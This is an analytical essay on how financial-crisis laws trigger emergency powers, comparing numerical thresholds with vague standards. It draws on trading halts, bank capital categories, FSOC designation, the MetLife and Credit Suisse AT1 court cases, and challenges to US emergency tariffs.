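Both triggers limit the harm from false alarms, but for different reasons. An unnecessary trading halt lasts only 15 minutes. Closing a bank is drastic and hard to reverse, but a bank whose capital ratio has fallen to 2 percent is rarely healthy, so regulators seldom close a healthy one. The drawback of waiting for such a low ratio is that they act late.

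None of these numerical triggers was enough to deal with a whole crisis. The fourth trading halt came on March 18, 2020, the same day the Fed announced its lending program for money funds. The exchanges could halt trading without any finding, but a halt could not supply the cash investors wanted. To authorize the lending program, the Fed's governors had to decide that circumstances were unusual and exigent.

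## Choosing between a standard, a number and a mixture

The choice between a number and a standard depends partly on how often officials will need the power and how much one case resembles the next. The exchanges could use a number to trigger their trading halts because they respond to the same event each time, a sharp fall in share prices. The Fed's governors were responding to a pandemic, for which nobody had prepared a numerical threshold.

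### When a number is worth writing

Kaplow treats the choice as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers must decide their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use because people must work out what a standard requires before they act, and an official or judge must do so again afterwards. A rule is worth its higher initial cost when similar cases arise often, because lawmakers only have to decide its content once.

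Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s each time. Over n cases, the rule costs R + nr and the standard costs S + ns. If the rule is cheaper to apply, it is cheaper overall when:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

In a hypothetical example, a legislature could spend $10 million on researching and drafting a rule, or $1 million on a standard. Each application costs $10,000 under the rule and $100,000 under the standard. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $90,000 per case, so it breaks even at 100 cases. With these figures, Congress would have been right in 1991 to define the three lowest bank capital categories numerically and to use a standard for the systemic risk exception. In less than five years, 569 banks fell into those categories, while officials have announced action under the exception in only six episodes.

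In an emergency, however, drafting and staff time are a tiny part of the cost. Delay and mistakes cost far more, so r and s should include them. Suppose officials need a day to apply a standard, the delay costs $2 billion, and their mistakes cost another $1 billion on average. A number takes effect at once, but it fits new kinds of crisis badly, so its mistakes cost $4 billion on average. The standard costs $3 billion in total, so it is cheaper than the number however many emergencies there are. If better data reduced the cost of the number's mistakes to $2 billion, the number would save $1 billion per emergency compared with the standard. That would recover even a $500 million drafting cost in the first emergency.

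The rarity of emergencies does not by itself rule out a number. It matters mainly because lawmakers have few past cases to base one on, and the next crisis may not resemble them. Rarity also makes a standard harder to apply, because most officials will have had little practice.

Counting only official findings also understates how often people use the law. Even in years when no bank fails, large depositors have to guess whether a rescue would cover them. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when it is easier to find out how the rule applies to them. The depositors' guesswork is therefore a reason to prefer numbers, and the count of six episodes leaves it out.

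### Why most alarms are false

Rarity creates another problem for a numerical trigger. Suppose a country has a financial crisis in 4 percent of years, and an indicator crosses its threshold in 70 percent of crisis years (its hit rate) and 20 percent of calm years (its false-alarm rate). In 1,000 years there would be 40 crises, and the indicator would signal 28 of them. It would also give a signal in 192 of the 960 calm years. Only 28 of the 220 signals, about 13 percent, would be right:

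(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.20) ≈ 0.13

The indicator is still informative. A signal roughly triples the chance of a crisis, from 4 to 13 percent, and without a signal the chance is 1.5 percent. But a law that closed banks whenever the indicator crossed its threshold would usually close them in a year without a crisis. For half the signals to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

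Officials who rely on judgment will be wrong just as often as the indicator if they recognize 70 percent of crises and wrongly see one in 20 percent of calm years. They have an advantage when the law has them judge only after something has already gone wrong. For example, if the chance of a crisis were 30 percent once a large bank had failed, a crisis signal with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be right 60 percent of the time. The systemic risk exception works somewhat like this, because the Treasury Secretary considers it only when a bank is in receivership or about to enter it.

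### How the cost of errors moves the threshold

Officials may be right to act on a signal that is usually wrong. Let M be the extra loss when they miss a crisis, and F the cost of acting in a calm year. If a signal is right with probability p, acting on it is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. For the indicator above, this means a missed crisis must cost more than about seven times as much as a false alarm. Asking banks to hold slightly more capital for a year could easily meet that condition.

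The same reasoning determines where to set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more crises and produces more false alarms. The table uses invented rates, in which a high threshold catches 40 percent of crises with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a middle one catches 70 percent with a rate of 20 percent, and a low one catches 90 percent with a rate of 45 percent. It covers 1,000 years with 40 crises and counts each false alarm as one unit of loss. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

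| Threshold | Missed crises | False alarms | Total cost if a missed crisis costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never act** | 40 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| **High** | 24 | 48 | **168** | 528 | 1,248 |
| **Middle** | 12 | 192 | 252 | **432** | 792 |
| **Low** | 4 | 432 | 452 | 512 | **632** |

The best threshold falls as missed crises become more damaging, even though the indicator's accuracy stays the same, so lawmakers cannot choose a threshold from better statistics alone. If they write a number into the law, they also have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed crisis. If they write a standard, they leave that decision to an official, who may never state it.

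Evidence from the 2008 crisis shows how much this decision matters. *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012), estimates what the minimum leverage ratio should have been for the world's largest banks. Guarding against failure would have required a ratio above 7 percent, while a ratio of about 4 percent would have minimized missed failures and false alarms combined. When the speech was given, regulators were planning an international minimum of 3 percent.

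In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) studied 116 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed or needed a government rescue. The leverage ratio that best separated these banks from the rest was 4.15 percent. At that cutoff, the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 40 percentage points, the widest gap of any cutoff.

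Giving the two rates equal weight treats a missed failure as about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, because one missed failure lowers the hit rate by 1/42 and one false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/74. Applied to a country with crises in 4 percent of years, the same method would treat a missed crisis as 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A drafter could reasonably accept either ratio, but should know which one the number implies.

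### The case for simple numbers

In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic argument for binding officials, using the example of a flood plain. A government prefers that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defenses. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the money. Builders foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

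Bank creditors are in much the same position as the builders. A government wants them to believe they will lose money if their bank fails, so that they will avoid reckless banks. But when a large bank is failing, a rescue may be the best choice left, and creditors know it. Well-meaning and competent officials do not solve this problem, because creditors expect them to choose a rescue when it is the best option. A rule that officials cannot waive would solve it, if creditors believed the rule would hold. Regulators described a similar benefit when they told GAO that prompt corrective action helped state officials resist pressure to keep banks open.

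The argument for rules is strong when they require officials to close a bank or let creditors take losses. It is much weaker for a number that triggers a rescue, because such a trigger would add to moral hazard. Even a strict rule against rescues is credible only if creditors expect the government to obey it when the alternative is a depression. Congress can also write an exception into the rule, as it did in 1991 when it adopted the least-cost rule together with the systemic risk exception.

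Firms and investors also find it easier to plan around a number than a phrase. A bank can use the capital categories to work out how much equity it needs to avoid regulatory restrictions. Predictability is less useful when people can avoid the consequences of a trigger by acting before it is reached, as investors in money funds did in March 2020.

Haldane and Madouros make a further argument, which would apply even if nobody put pressure on officials. They distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. When the odds are known, a formula that uses all the available information should do best. Under uncertainty, someone has to estimate the formula from a limited record, and a complicated one will partly fit accidents of the past. As Aikman and colleagues explain, forecasting errors have three sources:

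prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from leaving out things that matter. Variance measures how much the forecasts would change if a different sample had produced the formula. Noise is the unavoidable error. A simple rule usually has more bias but less variance, and with little data the lower variance can matter more. Haldane and Madouros tested this with artificial share prices generated by a formula they had chosen. A simpler formula forecast volatility better than the true one until the forecaster had about 400 years of daily prices.

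They also found the pattern among real banks. In a sample of about 100 large banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention, risk-weighted capital ratios before the crisis did not differ significantly between the failures and the survivors, but simple leverage ratios did, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. They also combined five common measures of a bank's health into a formula to predict failures among American banks. When they estimated the formula from only 100 banks, it did worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

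Their results for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, give less support to simple measures, because the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, and some may have met it while buying riskier assets, which would make the ratio less informative. Aikman and colleagues report that the leverage ratio was also a weaker predictor for the large American banks in their sample, which fits the second explanation.

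This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once officials use it as a target. Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, draws on a working paper to argue that the later leverage requirement does not seem to have caused excessive risk-taking. This evidence supports using a leverage ratio alongside risk-weighted requirements more strongly than it supports using one alone.

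A larger limitation is that none of these tests compares a formula with an official's judgment. They compare only simple formulas with complicated ones. Kaplow treats a rule's complexity as a separate question from whether to use a rule or judgment. A rule can be very complicated, as was Basel II, the 347-page international capital agreement of 2004. Haldane and Madouros wanted both simpler rules and more discretion for supervisors. Aikman and colleagues likewise want judgment to supplement their warning signals, and note that future crises may differ from the last one. Their evidence supports giving officials a few robust measures to start from, but not making any of them decisive.

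### A number that officials may override

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010 to make banks build up capital during credit booms and let them use it in bad times. The buffer's guide rate is a numerical presumption, meaning officials start with the number but may depart from it if they give reasons.

The calculation begins with the ratio of private borrowing to GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. If borrowing is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the credit-to-GDP gap is 6 percentage points. The guide rate is zero for gaps of up to 2 points and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 points or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

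guide rate = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 gives 2.5 × 4/8, or 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $1.25 billion of additional capital. A bank that fell short could stay open but would have to limit dividends and bonuses.

False alarms do fairly little harm here, since they mostly make credit a little more expensive, so an indicator that is usually wrong can still be used to set the buffer. The sliding scale also avoids a sudden penalty. When the gap rises from 5.9 to 6.1 points, the rate rises by only about 0.06 percentage points, so banks have little reason to dispute the measurement.

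The power to depart from the guide matters most in a crisis. A recession lowers GDP, so the credit-to-GDP ratio can rise even if nobody borrows more. A binding formula could then require more capital just when banks need to use the capital they already have. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1 percent to zero in response to the pandemic, without waiting for the credit-to-GDP gap to change.

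A presumption therefore avoids much of the rigidity of a number, but it keeps the weakness of discretion that worried Kydland and Prescott. Officials can always find a reason not to raise the buffer during a boom, when banks are profitable and restraint is unpopular. The European Union reduces this problem somewhat by requiring national authorities to publish the guide rate, the rate they chose and their justification, so critics can see how far the chosen rate departs from the guide.

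### Size thresholds that open a review

Lawmakers and regulators can also use numbers to decide which cases deserve attention and leave the final decision to judgment. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, once did this. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Council place a nonbank financial company under Fed supervision if the company's financial distress or the nature of its business "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". This is a pre-harm trigger because the Council can use it before the company has done any damage.

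Under guidance that the Council issued in 2012, a company normally entered the review if it had at least $50 billion of assets and met at least one of five other thresholds:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure investors against the company's default
- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
- $20 billion of debt
- assets equal to 15 times its equity
- short-term debt equal to 10 percent of its assets

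An insurer with $60 billion of assets and $25 billion of debt would therefore enter the review. An investment firm with $45 billion of assets would not, even if its assets were 20 times its equity. The Council could still choose to examine such a firm. Companies that entered the review went through two further stages, in which the Council studied their business and their links to other firms. The Council voted after these stages, and designation required two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair.

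These thresholds saved the Council from investigating thousands of firms and let most of those firms see that they were probably safe from designation. They did little to clarify what "threat" meant, and MetLife's successful court challenge was to the Council's later judgment rather than to the thresholds. A firm could also get below $50 billion without reducing the danger by moving risky businesses to an affiliate.

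The thresholds were also easy to withdraw. They were part of interpretive guidance in an appendix to the Council's 2012 rule, according to the Federal Register (2023), so the Council could replace them without asking Congress. It dropped the numerical first stage in 2019 and did not restore it when it rewrote the guidance in 2023. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose another version, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as generally a return to the 2019 approach. The comment period closed on May 14, and the Council does not seem to have adopted a final version yet.

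The proposal, published on GovInfo, would change the outcome of close cases without changing the statute. In 2023 the Council interpreted a threat as something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. It now proposes to require a threat of impairment bad enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", and acknowledges that this is a higher threshold. The Council would consider a single company only if addressing an activity across the industry could not adequately deal with the risk.

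The proposal would also restore two tests. The Council would assess how likely a company is to get into serious distress, and would designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of failing, its failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and Fed supervision would halve that chance. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion. If supervision costs $3 billion, the Council would not designate the company, even though its failure would be a disaster. The cost-benefit test makes the Council's reasoning easier to check, but only if someone can estimate the 1 percent with reasonable confidence. For rare failures, a small change in that estimate could reverse the decision.

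### A minimum of five eligible firms

A number can also set an outer limit on a vague word. When Congress restricted Section 13(3) in 2010, it required programs to have "broad-based eligibility" but did not say how broad. Long's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* explains that Congress wanted to prevent loans like those for Bear Stearns and AIG while still letting the Fed create programs for whole markets.

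The Fed defined the phrase in a 2015 regulation. A program must provide liquidity to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system, have at least five eligible persons or firms, and not be intended to help specific companies avoid bankruptcy.

The minimum of five rules out the most obvious abuse, a supposedly broad program for one or two firms. Anyone can check whether a program meets it, and frightened investors cannot change the count by withdrawing money, as they can with a money fund's liquidity ratio. But the regulation counts eligible firms, not borrowers. The Fed could open a program to all insurers above a certain size, find that six qualify, and lend to only one. The minimum would not prevent that, and a critic would have to rely on the vaguer test of the program's purpose.

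The minimum could also block a sensible lending program. If four firms handled most of a new payments market and all four ran short of cash, a program limited to them would not qualify, however serious the danger. The Fed could probably meet the minimum by widening eligibility to include smaller firms, without changing much in practice.

The five-firm minimum also does nothing to clarify "unusual and exigent circumstances", which the Board must still judge separately.

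### A declared crisis and a breached ratio

The Squam Lake Working Group's *An Expedited Resolution Mechanism for Distressed Financial Firms* (2009) proposed making a standard and a number depend on each other. Under the proposal, banks would issue bonds that turn into shares in an emergency. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $3 billion of equity and $5 billion of these bonds. Converting the bonds cancels the $5 billion debt and raises the bank's equity to $8 billion without public money.

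The bonds would convert only under a double trigger. Regulators would have to declare a systemic crisis, and the bank would have to breach a condition in the bond contract, such as a minimum ratio of tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets.

Each condition corrects a problem with the other. If a low ratio alone triggered conversion, a badly run bank could shed its debt in an ordinary year, and its managers would feel less pressure to avoid losses. If a declaration alone triggered conversion, sound banks' bonds would convert too, so banks would gain less by staying sound. Regulators would also face enormous political pressure over the declaration. The group considered but rejected replacing the declaration with an economy-wide number, because such data are imprecise, arrive late and are later revised.

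Requiring two conditions before acting can reduce false alarms, but it also misses more crises. The earlier indicator gave 28 correct signals and 192 false ones, so 13 percent of its signals were right. If action also required a signal from an independent test that detects 80 percent of crises and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of calm years, about 22 correct signals and 19 false ones would remain, and 54 percent would be right. Missed crises would rise from 12 to about 18 out of 40. In practice the tests would not be fully independent, since the same bad news can lead regulators to declare a crisis and push a bank below its required ratio, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

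The double trigger also has the weaknesses of both its parts. Regulators may hesitate to declare a crisis because the announcement could frighten depositors, and a capital ratio may reflect losses too late. Silicon Valley Bank's parent still reported healthy capital when the bank failed, so such bonds would probably not have converted even if regulators had declared a crisis.

Banks later issued many bonds of this general type, known as contingent convertibles or CoCos, but most did not require a declared crisis. The Cato Institute's *Bailouts, Capital, or CoCos* describes bonds that convert when a bank's tier 1 ratio falls below a threshold and concludes from three European cases that they have not worked as regulators intended.

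The same difficulty arose at Credit Suisse, which needed a rescue in March 2023 even though it had reported a core capital ratio of 14.1 percent for the end of 2022, far above the numerical triggers in its bonds. The Swiss regulator ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds under a separate clause that applied when the bank received extraordinary government support.

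## What happens when a finding is contested

About 3,000 holders of those Credit Suisse bonds appealed, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for the write-off. The parties disputed whether emergency loans to a bank short of cash counted as the kind of government support described in the bonds' terms.

The trigger's wording can decide a case like this one, but in many others it matters less than who is allowed to sue or what officials wrote down when they made the finding.

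### Who can sue

In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show that a decision harmed her and that a ruling could remedy the harm. Few people can easily show this about a rescue. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, for example, got all their money in March 2023. The other banks that had to pay the levy to cover the cost probably had the best claim, but many of them had also benefited when the run ended. No court seems to have ruled on whether the trigger for the systemic risk exception was met. A depositor who loses money because officials decline to use the exception has certainly been harmed, but the law doesn't require officials to use it.

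The best-known lawsuit over Section 13(3) failed for a similar reason. Starr International, a large shareholder in AIG, sued over the terms of the 2008 loan, which gave the government almost 80 percent of the insurer. In 2015 a trial judge agreed that Section 13(3) did not let the Fed demand shares, but he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling against the Fed, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue. Neither ruling depended on whether circumstances were "unusual and exigent".

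How easily a finding can be contested also depends on who makes it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means unreasonable or badly explained. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency under this act. A court can still rule that he lacked a power, but it can't overturn his finding merely because he explained it badly. Congress therefore makes a finding easier to contest if it assigns the decision to the Treasury Secretary instead of the President, even if the trigger is the same.

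### Deference after *Loper Bright*

From 1984 to 2024, American judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

This may not make every vague trigger easier to challenge, because the Court also said that Congress can give an agency discretion, and often does so with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then has to determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

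*Loper Bright* is likely to matter more where a trigger is ambiguous or unspecific than where it is vague in degree, as two disputes over the systemic risk exception illustrate. In 2008 officials decided that the exception could cover the whole banking industry and not only a single failing bank. That is a question about what the statute means, and a judge would now answer it without deferring to them. In 2023 officials predicted that uninsured depositors' losses would have "serious" effects, and a judge would probably still give them wide latitude on such a prediction.

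Lawyers can often present the same dispute as one about what the legal standard means or one about the facts. A plaintiff would say that officials misunderstood "financial stability", and the government would say that they understood it and made a judgment about the facts.

### Why MetLife won

Even when a court accepts that a decision was within officials' discretion, it can require them to explain it. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the Commerce Secretary could reasonably have added a citizenship question to the census, but sent the decision back because the reason he gave was not the real one. Courts also assess an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers find later. If someone had challenged the 2023 guarantees, the government would have had to rely mainly on Tetrick's memorandum and the other records from that weekend. The sentences that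 seem to come from the Wachovia memorandum would have been easy to attack.

In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council placed the insurer MetLife under Fed supervision, using a trigger that requires only that a company's distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability. A federal court overturned the decision in 2016 because of flaws in the council's reasoning. *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (Skinner, 2025) describes two failures that the court found.

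The Council did not follow its own guidance in MetLife's case. In that guidance, it had defined a threat as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy, and had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. It did not show that the damage would be that severe, and it never assessed MetLife's vulnerability.

The Council had also deliberately left out what supervision would cost MetLife. The statute does not mention this cost, but it requires the Council to consider any other risk-related factors it deems "appropriate". The judge relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an agency deciding whether regulation is "appropriate" must normally consider cost. The vague word therefore helped MetLife, which would have had a weaker argument under a closed list of factors that omitted cost.

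The judge did not find that MetLife was harmless, so the Council could have tried again with better reasons. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, after a change of administration, and no higher court ruled on the case. *Loper Bright* would probably have made little difference, since the Council had lost even under the more deferential approach.

An agency can respond to this defeat by reasoning more carefully or by promising less in its guidance. In 2023 the Council did the latter, removing its commitments to weigh costs and to consider how likely a company was to get into distress. That made its future findings harder to challenge for breaking its own rules, but it gave officials no better evidence for them.

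### Twenty-four hours under Title II

A court took more than a year to decide MetLife's case. The government can't wait that long to put a failing company into receivership, so Congress limited what a court may consider under Title II. If the company's board agrees to the receivership, there is no hearing. If it objects, the Treasury Secretary must ask the federal district court in Washington for an order. Under section 5382, the judge may review only two of the Secretary's seven findings: that the company is in default or in danger of default, and that it meets the legal definition of a financial company. The judge decides only whether each of these findings was arbitrary and capricious.

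If the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. If she rules against the Secretary, she must give her reasons, and he can correct the petition and file it again immediately. The company can appeal within 30 days, but the higher courts may consider only the same two findings, and no court can suspend the receivership in the meantime. The hearing is secret, and anyone who recklessly discloses it faces up to five years in prison.

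Congress had the court review the findings that it can most easily check from accounts and documents. Under this procedure, the court does not review the findings that failure would have "serious adverse effects on financial stability", that no private rescue is available, or that receivership would help.

There is a good case for this division, because a judge can compare a company's debts with its cash in a day but can hardly predict how thousands of creditors will react to a bankruptcy. However, it disadvantages a company that is weak but harmless. If an insurer is about to default and its managers can show that ordinary insolvency proceedings would endanger nobody else, they have a strong argument against using Title II, but the judge cannot consider it. Creditors are in a worse position because only the company can oppose the petition.

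Congress had taken another approach in October 2008, when it created the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review and related matters*, courts could review the Treasury Secretary's actions under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard, but they could not enjoin the program's main powers except to remedy a constitutional violation. The 2008 law mostly limited the remedies a judge could order, whereas Title II limits the issues a judge can consider. The sponsors of recent AI bills have had to make the same choice about court review.

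### The Credit Suisse bonds

Credit Suisse's bonds were Additional Tier 1 (AT1) instruments, which count toward a bank's capital because they can absorb losses while it is still open. According to ION Analytics, a prospectus for one of them allowed a write-off after either a "Contingency Event", which depended on the bank's capital ratio, or a "Viability Event", which depended on whether the bank could survive without official help.

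On March 19, 2023, the bank received emergency loans backed by a federal guarantee. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, treated this support as a Viability Event when it ordered the write-off. It also relied on an emergency ordinance that the government had amended the same day.

The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) gives the judges' reasons for revoking FINMA's write-off order. They read the clause as covering support that improved a bank's capital. They concluded that the Viability Event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the loans only gave it cash. Although FINMA had relied on the verbal trigger, the bank's healthy capital ratio still helped the bondholders win.

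The judges used ordinary rules for interpreting contracts, including the rule that an unclear term counts against the party that drafted it. They did not give FINMA the latitude that an American court might give an agency applying a vague statute. They also noted an email sent at 4:24 p.m. that Sunday, in which Credit Suisse said the bond terms did not permit a write-off.

FINMA's other arguments failed partly because the law was too vague. Taking bondholders' property seriously interferes with their rights, so Swiss law requires a clear legal basis for it. The court held that the Banking Act's general power to take protective measures was not specific enough, and that the ordinance did not define precisely enough when a write-off could take place. It also found the ordinance unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed its emergency power to FINMA instead of deciding itself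 whether the conditions were met. A vague trigger is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge when the power helps people than when it takes something from them.

*The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary from CDBF, a banking law center in Geneva, calls this reasoning formalistic. It argues that Credit Suisse had lost the market's confidence, so its healthy ratio would not have lasted and it could not have survived the weekend without new capital. UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse only with about 25 billion francs of protection, 9 billion from a government guarantee and 16 billion from the write-off. Investors also knew the risk, since the bonds had been trading at around 30 percent of face value.

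The commentary is persuasive about the economics, and Silicon Valley Bank had just failed despite a good capital ratio. It is less persuasive about the contract, because if the drafters had wanted any extraordinary government support to trigger a write-off, they could have left out the reference to capital. The low price shows that investors feared a loss, but not that they thought the clause allowed this write-off.

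FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The court suspended the ruling's effect, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, so the bonds remain worthless for now. The appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed how a related decision might affect it.

The September 16 decision concerned bonuses the government had canceled during the rescue. The law allowed measures on pay "for the duration" of government support, and a lower court had read this to mean that the government could only postpone bonuses. As cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* explains, the Supreme Court held that the phrase limited when the government could act, not how long the effects could last. The court also relied on an official explanation of the law that said measures could go as far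 as canceling bonuses.

The decision may encourage FINMA, because the Supreme Court preferred the bonus law's purpose to a narrow reading of its words. But that law expressly dealt with pay, while the main problem in the bond case is that the court there found no law clearly dealing with write-offs. The UK and the EU have mostly avoided this problem. Slaughter and May notes that their statutes give the authorities power to write off such bonds when a bank is no longer viable, so the bonds do not need a clause like Credit Suisse's.

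### The tariff cases

Courts have also recently been asked to interpret emergency language in American trade law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President use certain powers to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. In April 2025 President Trump declared that large and persistent trade deficits were such a threat and imposed tariffs on most countries. Importers argued that the deficits were not unusual because the country had run them for about half a century.

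The Supreme Court did not settle that argument. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, it held six to three that the act did not authorize tariffs at all. The decision depended on the meaning of the power to "regulate" imports, not on the size or novelty of the threat.

The Court of International Trade had come closer to ruling on the trigger in 2025. Some of the tariffs were meant to make Canada, Mexico and China act against drug trafficking. The court ruled that these tariffs did not "deal with" trafficking because they only put pressure on other governments. It limited the power by interpreting that phrase, without deciding what counts as extraordinary.

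After the Supreme Court's decision, Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary import charge to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The charge can't exceed 15 percent or last more than 150 days unless Congress extends it. The trigger is much harder to apply than these limits. In 1974 the United States had only recently stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price, and officials had several ways of measuring a payments deficit, including one based on changes in official reserves. With a floating currency, foreign investment largely offsets a trade deficit, so a country can have a huge trade deficit without a payments deficit in the older sense.

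The government's lawyers had made much the same distinction in the earlier case, arguing that trade deficits were "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits. In May 2026 a divided panel of the Court of International Trade ruled against the new tariff. The majority held that Congress had meant the kinds of deficit officials measured in 1974, and that the President had relied on others, such as the trade deficit. The majority therefore did not need to decide how large a "large" deficit must be. The government appealed.

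### Disputes over numbers

A numerical threshold in the trade law would not have prevented that dispute. Even if Congress had written "a balance-of-payments deficit above 3 percent of GDP", the two sides would still have disagreed about which deficit to measure.

A similar dispute over bank capital proved expensive. During the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failing institution's debts exceeded its assets, as capital. In 1989 Congress stopped the institutions from counting most of it. Some immediately fell below their minimum capital ratios, although their loans had not changed, and regulators seized several of them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with the institutions and was liable for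 damages.

Even with a settled definition, people can disagree about the data. A bank with $1 billion of assets and $21 million of tangible equity is just above the 2 percent line for critically undercapitalized banks. If an examiner decides that one of its loans is worth $2 million less than the bank says, the ratio falls to 1.9 percent, so the bank has a strong reason to dispute the examiner's valuation.

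Title II contains a number that could cause similar trouble. A company that is neither a bank holding company nor under Fed supervision generally counts as financial only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities. A company that calculates its own share at 83 percent might have to argue over whether leasing trucks is a financial activity. A judge could at least follow that dispute in the 24 hours Title II allows for review. People can still contest a finding that rests on a number, but they usually have less to argue about.

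### Does "financial stability" give officials too much room?

Skinner, a law professor at the Wharton School, thinks vague mandates have let bank regulators make decisions that belong to Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act uses "financial stability" 108 times without defining it. As a result, she argues, regulators feel free to act on an imagined chain of disasters without showing that it is likely. Her examples include the Council's work on climate change. She says large banks would remain solvent even if they lost everything they had lent to carbon-heavy businesses, and that the Treasury Secretary never explained why the risk was systemic.

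Skinner's argument about March 2023 concerns triggers more directly. In 2010 Congress created a separate power to guarantee the debts of solvent banks during a "liquidity event". Officials must find either an exceptional and broad reduction in firms' ability to sell assets or borrow against them, or an "unusual and significant reduction" in their ability to borrow without collateral. Congress must then approve the guarantees by joint resolution. In 2020 Congress allowed such programs to cover deposits in accounts that pay no interest. Skinner argues that officials avoided this stricter power by combining the systemic risk exception with the Fed's emergency lending program, and so in effect protected all deposits.

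A strict trigger restrains officials less if they have a looser one available, but the need for a vote in Congress was probably a bigger obstacle over a weekend than the trigger's wording, which is also fairly vague. The guarantees also covered only two banks in receivership, as the 2010 reform required. Other banks received loans against collateral, not guarantees. First Republic used the Fed's new program and still failed, as Skinner herself recounts. Its depositors would have had little reason to leave if they had believed the government was protecting everyone.

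Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring defended the Council's broad power in a 2017 article. They argued that the threat of Fed supervision discourages financial companies from becoming dangerous, even if the Council seldom carries it out. General Electric's finance arm is some evidence for this view. It sold much of its business to escape supervision, and the Council released it in 2016. Under a fixed threshold, it could perhaps have stopped selling once it was just below the threshold. But uncertainty about the standard could also lead a harmless firm to give up useful business.

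MetLife's victory weakens the claim that undefined terms put officials beyond control, since a court overturned a finding made under one of the loosest triggers in financial law. Skinner is more persuasive about findings that are hard to challenge in court, such as those made under the systemic risk exception and much of the Council's work, including its recommendations to other regulators. For these, a definition would matter mainly by giving Congress, auditors and dissenting officials something specific to check.

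### Votes, inquiries and public trust

Officials who disagree with a finding can contest it before anyone sues. The Council approved MetLife's designation by nine votes to one, over the dissent of its independent member with insurance expertise. His published objections gave the company an argument from inside the Council. This sort of dissent is easy to write when the trigger is vague, but the majority can easily dismiss it by replying that it weighed the evidence differently.

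Legislators can investigate afterwards. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry into Credit Suisse's collapse reported that the bank had met its capital requirements, and the Federal Administrative Court cited this in its ruling against FINMA. In the United States, congressional anger over the 2008 rescues led to the limits on Section 13(3) and the systemic risk exception. Congress has less control over the Council because it is funded by a levy on large financial firms instead of an annual appropriation. Skinner notes that some members of Congress have proposed changing this.

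A disputed finding can also damage trust among people who were not directly involved. UBS compensated Credit Suisse shareholders while the AT1 bondholders got nothing, which reversed the order of losses investors expected. Prices of other European banks' AT1 bonds fell the next day, and European regulators had to announce that they would make shareholders bear losses first.

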